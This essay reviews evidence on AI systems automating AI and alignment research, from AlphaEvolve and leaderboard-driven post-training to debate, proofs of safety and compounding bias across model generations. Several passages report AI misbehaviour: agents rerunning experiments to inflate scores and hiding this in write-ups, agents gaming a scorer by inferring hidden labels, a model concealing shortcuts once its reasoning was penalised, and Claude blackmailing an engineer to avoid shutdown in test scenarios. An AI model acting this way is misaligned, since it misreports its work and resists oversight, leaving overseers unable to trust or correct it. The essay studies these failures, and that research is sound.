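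Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows what a system can do when its evaluator is accurate and takes little compute to run. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues describe a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and a search builds on the best ones. One result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

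Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this is a feedback loop, but a weak one. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive reductions of 1%. People also chose the programs to improve and wrote the evaluators.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the same kind of search to an agent's own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove a change beneficial, whereas this system makes the change and tests the result. The agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, including its tools and instructions. It modifies that code, and the system scores the new version on programming tasks. An archive keeps earlier versions, so a mediocre agent can still be the ancestor of a good one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%.

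Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that this isn't true of other skills, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at changing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what to change next. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents can rewrite that procedure because it is part of their own code.

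The most informative experiment tested whether a procedure improved on some tasks is useful on others. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents evolve on two tasks (predicting whether research papers would be accepted and designing rewards for robots), then moved them to a third, grading solutions to olympiad problems. The transferred agents were still effective at generating better agents. In an ablation, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that modifies the agents rather than the part that does the task.

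This is more direct evidence than any conjecture-proving loop has produced that one gain can make the next easier. It comes from finite benchmarks, though, and the improvements included a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, which help an agent greatly when first added but much less when added again. The language model also stayed fixed, and its abilities probably limit how good the surrounding code can become.

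### A loop that stopped trusting its own score

Shi and colleagues automated a larger part of AI development. Their agents worked on post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and entered the resulting model in a public contest on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents tried different changes to the data or the method. Another agent then read the results and wrote the plan for the next round. The agents had an internal development score to guide them, and the contest's leaderboard provided an external one:

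| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3 the agents raised the development score sharply, mainly by fitting equation puzzles, their weakest category. Their score in that category rose from about 0.65, where it had long been stuck, to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When a follow-up experiment gave the equation puzzles less weight, the internal score for the category fell but the leaderboard score did not. The planning agent then stopped asking for higher development scores and looked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. The final model came 8th among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human submission.

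Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery because the loop changed what it treated as evidence. But people had given the planning agent fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and watch the gap between the two scores. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best of the campaign. The case therefore supports the lesson from the proof loops that a self-improving system needs an external signal, and shows that agents can use one well.

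The last gain is less certain. It was only one point on the leaderboard, and by round 2 random variation had made small differences in the development score unreliable. The agents also checked the leaderboard after every round, so it was not a fully independent test. These results come from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's intermediate results, as a human team would. It failed because unnoticed variation accumulated along with the intended changes. In the working design, every experiment started from the same human-checked base. This kept comparisons fair but left little room for gains to build on each other, because only the plan and the record of findings carried over between rounds.

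### Attempts at whole research projects

AI agents have done less well when they had to invent a method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test called InnovationEval. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new post-training technique. Their work was compared with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method was too new to be in either model's training data.

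Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal running time, and without the part of the score that came from reruns, its share of the gain fell to 15%. Fable's technique gave no real improvement.

Both models had exploited the noise by rerunning nearly identical experiments when they made little progress and keeping the best results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

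Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several discouraging experiments. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out a known idea, a problem that a proof checker would not have detected.

The comparison sets a higher bar for the models than it appears to, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent one presumably fail. It also covers only one method, so the result may not hold for others. The finding about misleading reports is probably more robust, because it concerns how the models behaved rather than which problem was chosen.

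Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents an even less defined task. They had well-resourced agents work on the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The authors rejected the agents' papers on both questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study comprised only five runs, and that nine of eleven coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. That did not happen, but one reviewer found the choice of experiments bizarre and hard to understand.

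The original authors know the question better than any other reviewer, though they may favour their own approach. Ordinary peer review is easier to pass. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Passing once at that rate is weak evidence of quality, especially if the system's makers could submit several papers.

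Agents do better when they can test many ideas against a clear score. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically implements a language model's research ideas and runs them on GPUs. An evolutionary search guided by the results found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard one. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise. But training the model on the results with reinforcement learning raised the average score of its ideas without raising the best score. The model settled on simple ideas, a loss of variety much like the one that stalled the proof loops.

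### Signs of acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic

Public experiments may understate what the leading companies can do, since those companies have stronger models and far more computing power. The companies also choose what to publish, and the evaluation group METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to research lean towards successes and that those contributions are hard to measure against human effort. An alternative is to look at the pace of progress.

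In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Part of this contrast comes from how slow the earlier period was. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop is about as large as the total drop the earlier trend line implies over three and a half years, so the loss can have changed very little between GPT-4 and early 2026.

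The same report gives OpenAI's evidence that AI contributed. The company's agents independently completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and its coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. This evidence shows that agents are doing more of the work, but not how much of the fall in loss they caused.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers a possible explanation for the sudden fall in loss that doesn't require any contribution from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and one of its executives described the model behind the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Human ideas that accumulated over that time, together with unused computing power, could have caused the fall, and the loss record doesn't rule this out.

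Loss and capability have also diverged. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indices that combine many benchmarks show no break in OpenAI's progress to match the one in loss. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends on the measure. METR researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

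The evidence from Anthropic is more direct but mostly secret. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

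In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the blogger proposes one such interpretation, based on public data. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, which may simply be when it began to benefit from the same training method.

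METR saw evidence that outsiders have not seen, which is a good reason to take its conclusion seriously. Still, outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, and a curve of overall progress is not enough to confirm it. A company could provide better evidence by withholding its newest models from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their results with those of the other teams.

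### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI can speed up the work of researchers, but their experiments still need computers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour and experiment compute:

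rate of progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

Doubling the left side with no extra compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the labour needed to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, about twelvefold, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

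The square root is an assumption about how well labour can replace compute. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Cotra's formula. When it is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping. The table shows the rate of progress for three elasticities if labour and compute have equal weight and experiment compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
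|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | 266 times as fast |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the rate of progress, whereas with an elasticity of 2 the rate could in principle rise without limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model put it well above 1, so labour could largely replace compute. Their second model, which assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, put it close to zero. The same data is therefore consistent with both an explosive loop and one that compute holds back almost completely. The sample is also small, and none of it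 comes from a time when AI did much of the research.

Recent events may be more informative. If algorithmic progress at Anthropic has tripled without a comparable increase in experiment compute, that rules out an elasticity as low as 0.5 with equal weights. But METR's uncertainty range is too wide to support that conclusion. Agents might also find ways to learn more from each experiment, which would have the same effect as extra compute.

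Other parts of the work can be bottlenecks too. Readers responding to a model by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed an extreme case in which researchers spend half their time coding and nothing can substitute for the other half. Even instant coding could then only double their output. If a company's code output rises much more than that, either the code must be less valuable or the other work must also be speeding up.

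### Choosing research questions

Limited compute makes the choice of experiments important. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's essay *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a scale from people writing all the code to agents designing and training their own successors. By May 2026 Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, but deciding which problems matter remained a bottleneck. That percentage probably overstates Claude's share of research progress, because people delegate routine code first.

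The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly observes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Chen and colleagues divide this bottleneck into two problems. The first is verification. A system that could reliably measure how research directions turned out could learn to choose good ones. The second is deciding what is worth measuring, which a better evaluator does not help with. For example, a benchmark can rank ten ways of improving a model's arithmetic without showing whether arithmetic is the right thing to work on.

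There have been attempts to define an interesting question formally. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposed measuring interest by how much a learner's ability to compress its observations improves:

interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

If a learner needs 1,000 bits to store a set of results and discovers a rule that reduces this to 700, the results have an interest score of 300. Random noise and anything the learner already understands perfectly both score zero, because neither becomes easier to compress. A formula that predicts a model's loss from its size would score well because it replaces a long table of training runs.

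This captures part of what makes research valuable, and it suits a field that already measures its models by compression. But like the epiplexity of Finzi and colleagues, it does not distinguish important patterns from unimportant ones. It also gives a score only after the learner has studied the results, so a system would have to predict the score for experiments not yet run. Many researchers instead ask a language model what people would find interesting. This is practical, but it makes the language model a judge, with the weaknesses that judges showed in the training loops.

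### What changes when the learner can be redesigned

AI research also needs a reliable external signal, probably even more than formal mathematics does. The agents succeeded at making code faster, where results are easy to measure, and in a contest with an external leaderboard. They did worse when results were noisy, and worst when only experts could judge the work. Tasks with a clear score may also be easier in other ways, but the search for lucky runs in InnovationEval was a failure of measurement that could not happen in Lean.

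Task selection carries over in a different form. In Lean, someone has to judge which conjectures are relevant. Everyday improvements to AI systems need less of this judgement, because a real reduction in running time is useful whatever idea produced it. The difficulty is the cost of testing ideas. Dong and Ma's prover could make 32 attempts at every conjecture, but a company can afford only a few of its largest training runs and has to decide beforehand which ideas justify one.

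Where the proof loops stalled is a poor guide to where AI research would stall. Those loops could not change their own training method, so researchers had to repair a faulty reward between runs. In AI research, such repairs are part of the task. An agent good enough at AI research could redesign the reward or train a larger model. A larger model would also remove the limit that fixed capacity places on Chen and Li's growth theorem.

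The ability to change the learner also removes a safeguard. In a proof loop, the checker and the target problems stay the same, so anyone can compare round 200 with round 1. In AI research, each new generation of models would help write the next set of tests and interpret the results. A flaw in one generation's measurements, or a shift in its aims, could then shape the model that makes the next measurements.

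An AI system's research results can keep improving without the system getting better at improving. Chen and colleagues describe a pattern called scientific amnesia, in which results improve from one campaign to the next while the system accumulates no knowledge of method. One way to detect this is to give each new generation of models the same compute and a comparable research problem, and measure how much more it achieves than the last. Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval with later models, which would provide a series of these measurements as long as it can keep finding human methods that the models have not seen.

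## Whether the lessons carry over to alignment work

An AI system that designs its successor's training also influences what the successor will aim for. Alignment work is the effort to make those aims match what people intend, and AI systems that take over AI research would probably do much of this work. Good aims are harder to measure than fast code or high benchmark scores, so the lack of a proof checker would hinder a self-improving system most in alignment work.

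### Which parts have a score

The prover in a Lean loop tries to prove a formal statement with exactly one meaning. Nobody has written such a statement of what an AI system should want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the final authority on the values the company intends for its model Claude, is written in prose, and careful readers can disagree about whether a particular action complies with it.

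Failures can also be too rare for a test to catch. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and a test needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding the failure at least once. If the model holds ten million conversations a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Other failures may appear only after days of independent work, or only when a model has powers that nobody would give it in a test.

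A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) guarded against one form of this by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test scenarios. Those models would not know the particular tests, but they could still notice that a situation looks artificial.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many tasks like this. Researchers can't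 safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so they measure something else and then judge what the result implies.

| Task | How to score it | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw that researchers planted | They know where it is | Whether natural flaws resemble planted ones |
| Match a known answer without seeing it | Compare with the hidden answer | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answer |
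| Reduce a known kind of bad behaviour | Count how often it occurs in tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Prove a property of a program | Run a proof checker | Whether the property makes the program safe |
| Decide whether a model's aims are good | No agreed method | |

### Whether checking is easier than doing

If people can reliably check alignment research, they can leave much of the work to AI systems even without a formal score. Leike (2022) defended this plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* while at OpenAI. He argued that people need only build a system that makes more progress on alignment than they can, and then concentrate on evaluating what it produces, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

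Leike's examples of work that is easier to check than to do range from mathematics to smartphones, but the most relevant is peer review. He estimates that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees that agree could also both be wrong.

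Leike himself lists important exceptions. A reviewer may miss a flaw that a malicious system has deliberately hidden. A reviewer who suspects that code is dangerous can't simply run it to see what happens, and may find it easier to rewrite the code than to search it for traps.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main problem is the reviewer's own ignorance. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares people who would use AI for alignment research to a client who hires an expert in a field the client doesn't understand. The client asks for the wrong thing, misreads the answer and can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor. Worse, the client doesn't notice these mistakes, so they don't know to correct them on the next attempt.

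Wentworth also disputes the analogy with mathematics. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the belief that checking is easier than generating to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Because NP is defined that way, we can't infer from it that solutions to other problems are easy to check. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

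One reply is that the client can refuse any solution that is too hard to check and ask for a clearer one. This works for programs because many of them have obvious behaviour. It would work for alignment only if some good solutions are simple enough for people to follow.

The argument had started a year earlier, in the discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), where the objection was that a system trained to impress reviewers will learn to fool them as well as to do good work. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ promising proposals works, and picking the ones that look most promising won't find it.

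Another commenter replied that this calculation proves too much, because it also applies to proposals that people write and gives the same answer however skilled the reviewer is. The defence of the calculation was that human authors can examine their own reasoning and sometimes show it to others, whereas faking a humanlike line of thought may be easier for a model than following one.

The same discussion contains a better argument for the pessimists: checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields define precisely what they study, while alignment has no precise definitions of its central concepts. Cryptography is an example of how hard checking can be without such definitions. One commenter guessed that designing the AES cipher took about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a good cipher, and nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

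In his replies, Leike conceded that people probably couldn't reject every bad proposal unaided, but he expected people with AI assistants to be better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. OpenAI had some evidence for this, since critiques from a model had helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. But the task in that experiment wasn't hard for people, and the model was no better at it than they were.

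Wentworth and Leike often seem to have different work in mind. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), proposes starting with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, then using a great deal of it to help automate the conceptual research that they can't evaluate this way. The plan fits experience with the proof loops, where a model could safely do the search because the checker was already reliable. It still depends on progress in the first kind of research eventually helping people judge the second.

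### Debate as a stronger judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. The defender has to break its argument into parts, the critic picks the part it considers wrong, and the defender breaks that part down further. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the defender divides it into ten parts each time, three rounds lead to a single step, which is all the person has to examine.

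A flawed argument should lose such a contest if the critic finds the flaw and points it out. Leike describes an attempt to measure whether models report the flaws they find, by comparing the flaws a model can recognise with those it mentions when asked for a critique. The gap was small in OpenAI's tests, which is encouraging, but it didn't shrink as the models got larger. Two copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, in which case the critic would miss the flaw.

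Debate suits arguments in which one false step ruins the conclusion, as in a formal proof. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt that existing versions of debate can handle a safety assessment, which combines many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 5%.

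The overall assessment can be far too confident even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake. A critic could point out that the studies rely on a shared theory, but someone would still have to estimate how likely that theory is to be false and how much of the evidence depends on it. People can disagree about such estimates no matter how finely a debate divides the question.

Debate can still be useful if each remaining question is easier to judge than the original. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this on questions that experts can answer and novices can't. If a debate brings the novices' verdicts closer to the experts', it has improved their judgement, at least on questions of that kind.

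### Proofs of safety

Other researchers hope to bring the checker back by proving that an AI system is safe. Such a proof needs a formal model of the world, W, and a formal specification of safe behaviour, S. If C is the system, the theorem has the form

W and C together imply S.

A proof checker can confirm that the implication holds, but not that W describes the real world or that S captures what people mean by safe.

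Engineers might prove that the software in an insulin pump never delivers more than ten units an hour, which is a statement about the program alone. To prove that the patient's blood sugar stays within a safe range, they would also need equations for how the body responds to insulin, food and exercise. If the equations leave out exercise, the checker will still accept the proof, but the patient may collapse from low blood sugar after a run.

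The Lean loops have the same mistranslation problem, but on a much smaller scale because competition problems have clear meanings. For a general-purpose AI system, W would have to cover the people the system deals with, and S would have to define harm. AI systems could help write both, but people would have to judge whether the result was right, which is the kind of fuzzy task the proof was meant to avoid.

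In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds accepts verification as an important part of a safety portfolio but warns against claiming too much for it. He doubts, for example, that replacing learned models with explicit software would work as well for the tasks machine learning is best at. Proofs seem most useful for narrower questions about the programs around a model, such as whether one of them can send data to an unapproved address.

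### Agents that do alignment research

AI agents have already done well at alignment problems that have a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

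Here "teacher" means the weak model's accuracy, "student" means the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" means the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student accuracy of 70% recovers half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chat replies people prefer. The agents worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method the researchers tried worked only on mathematics. In a trial on Anthropic's production systems, one of the top methods gained half a point, which was within the noise.

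The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics test, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing single predictions and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones. The researchers had removed every label from the agents' workspace, but the scorer still leaked information, which a proof checker does not do in any harmful way.

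Wen and colleagues also ran into the loss of variety seen in the proof loops. When the agents chose their own research directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the strong model on its own answers. Assigning each agent a different direction kept their ideas varied and led to faster progress.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattering agreement with users, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised methods to retrain small models to reduce these behaviours. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement it achieved on each. With three benchmarks, a method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two and none on the other would score zero, whereas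 an ordinary average would give it one third.

The top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the team selected for further tests usually worked on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one comparison, agents working towards a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise. A varied set of tests can therefore do some of what a checker does, by making it harder to improve the score without improving the behaviour.

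After an average of about six hours of search, the best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write one proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

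In the experiment closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% in simulated audits of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet could try over 50 solutions on the same audit that produced the final score. The released model's training also had to address far more than ten behaviours.

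### Better scores without better behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues show that training can achieve little when it resembles the test too closely. Their test placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with more such data.

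But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because the test no longer reveals the problem, though most of it remains.

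Training worked better with very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice rather than making the choice itself. With about one twenty-eighth as much data, this training matched the best result on the original test and did better in the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs helped too. Better aims can therefore generalise, but the original test could not have shown which method achieved this, because both did equally well on it.

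*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a more direct conflict between a score and the behaviour behind it. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement and had less evidence for finding the remaining shortcuts. Google cites the case to show why it doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

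The padded conjectures in the Lean loops came from a faulty reward, but researchers could see the padding. A model's unstated reasons are harder to inspect, so a similar fault in alignment training could last much longer.

### How a bias could compound

A small bias could grow if each AI system trained the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which one generation of agents does much of the alignment research for its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time. Let b be the distance between a generation's aims and the intended ones, g the share of that distance that passes to the next generation, and e the new error that each generation adds:

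next b = g × b + e.

If half of the bias passes to the next generation (g = 0.5), the total bias levels off at twice the error that one generation adds. If all of it passes on (g = 1), the total reaches ten times that error after ten generations. If each generation amplifies the bias it inherits by a fifth (g = 1.2), the total reaches about 26 times that error over the same period. Real aims don't reduce to one number, but the formula has the same form as Zenil's account of drift. Tests that the agents didn't write and can't change would have to take the place of authentic data.

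Agents are more likely to amplify errors when they design their own measures of alignment. If a measure has a flaw, all research that relies on it will share the flaw, and later agents will learn from that research. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this can happen even if no agent is trying to deceive. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, and agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

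Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, then abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers can also learn from failures, as Anthropic did when its tests exposed the blackmail. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures that first appear in a system powerful enough to make recovery impossible.

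There is some evidence for single steps of this process. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers, the result was even worse than with a prompted judge. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in such dilemmas, so it had trouble choosing examples that would correct the same weakness in Claude. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also cite work by Africa and Mani, which found that training a model to respond consistently can entrench bad tendencies it already has.

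Models can also correct themselves if they have an external standard to follow. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data that improved its own behaviour, and the most important step was rewriting each answer to follow the relevant part of the constitution. The retrained model misbehaved in about 1% of the test dilemmas with that step and in 19% without it. The constitution is much less precise than a Lean statement, but it gave the model a standard that didn't come from its own habits.

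None of these experiments followed a bias through several generations, so they don't show whether g is above or below 1 in practice. The experiment in which Sonnet trained Opus covered one generation and ten known failures, and would probably have missed a subtle bias that the two models shared.

Alignment research could keep improving and still fall further behind the systems it is meant to make safe if capabilities research gets quicker feedback. The agents of Chen, Wen and Kirchner could test hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Agents studying failures that appear only after days of work would be able to make far fewer attempts.
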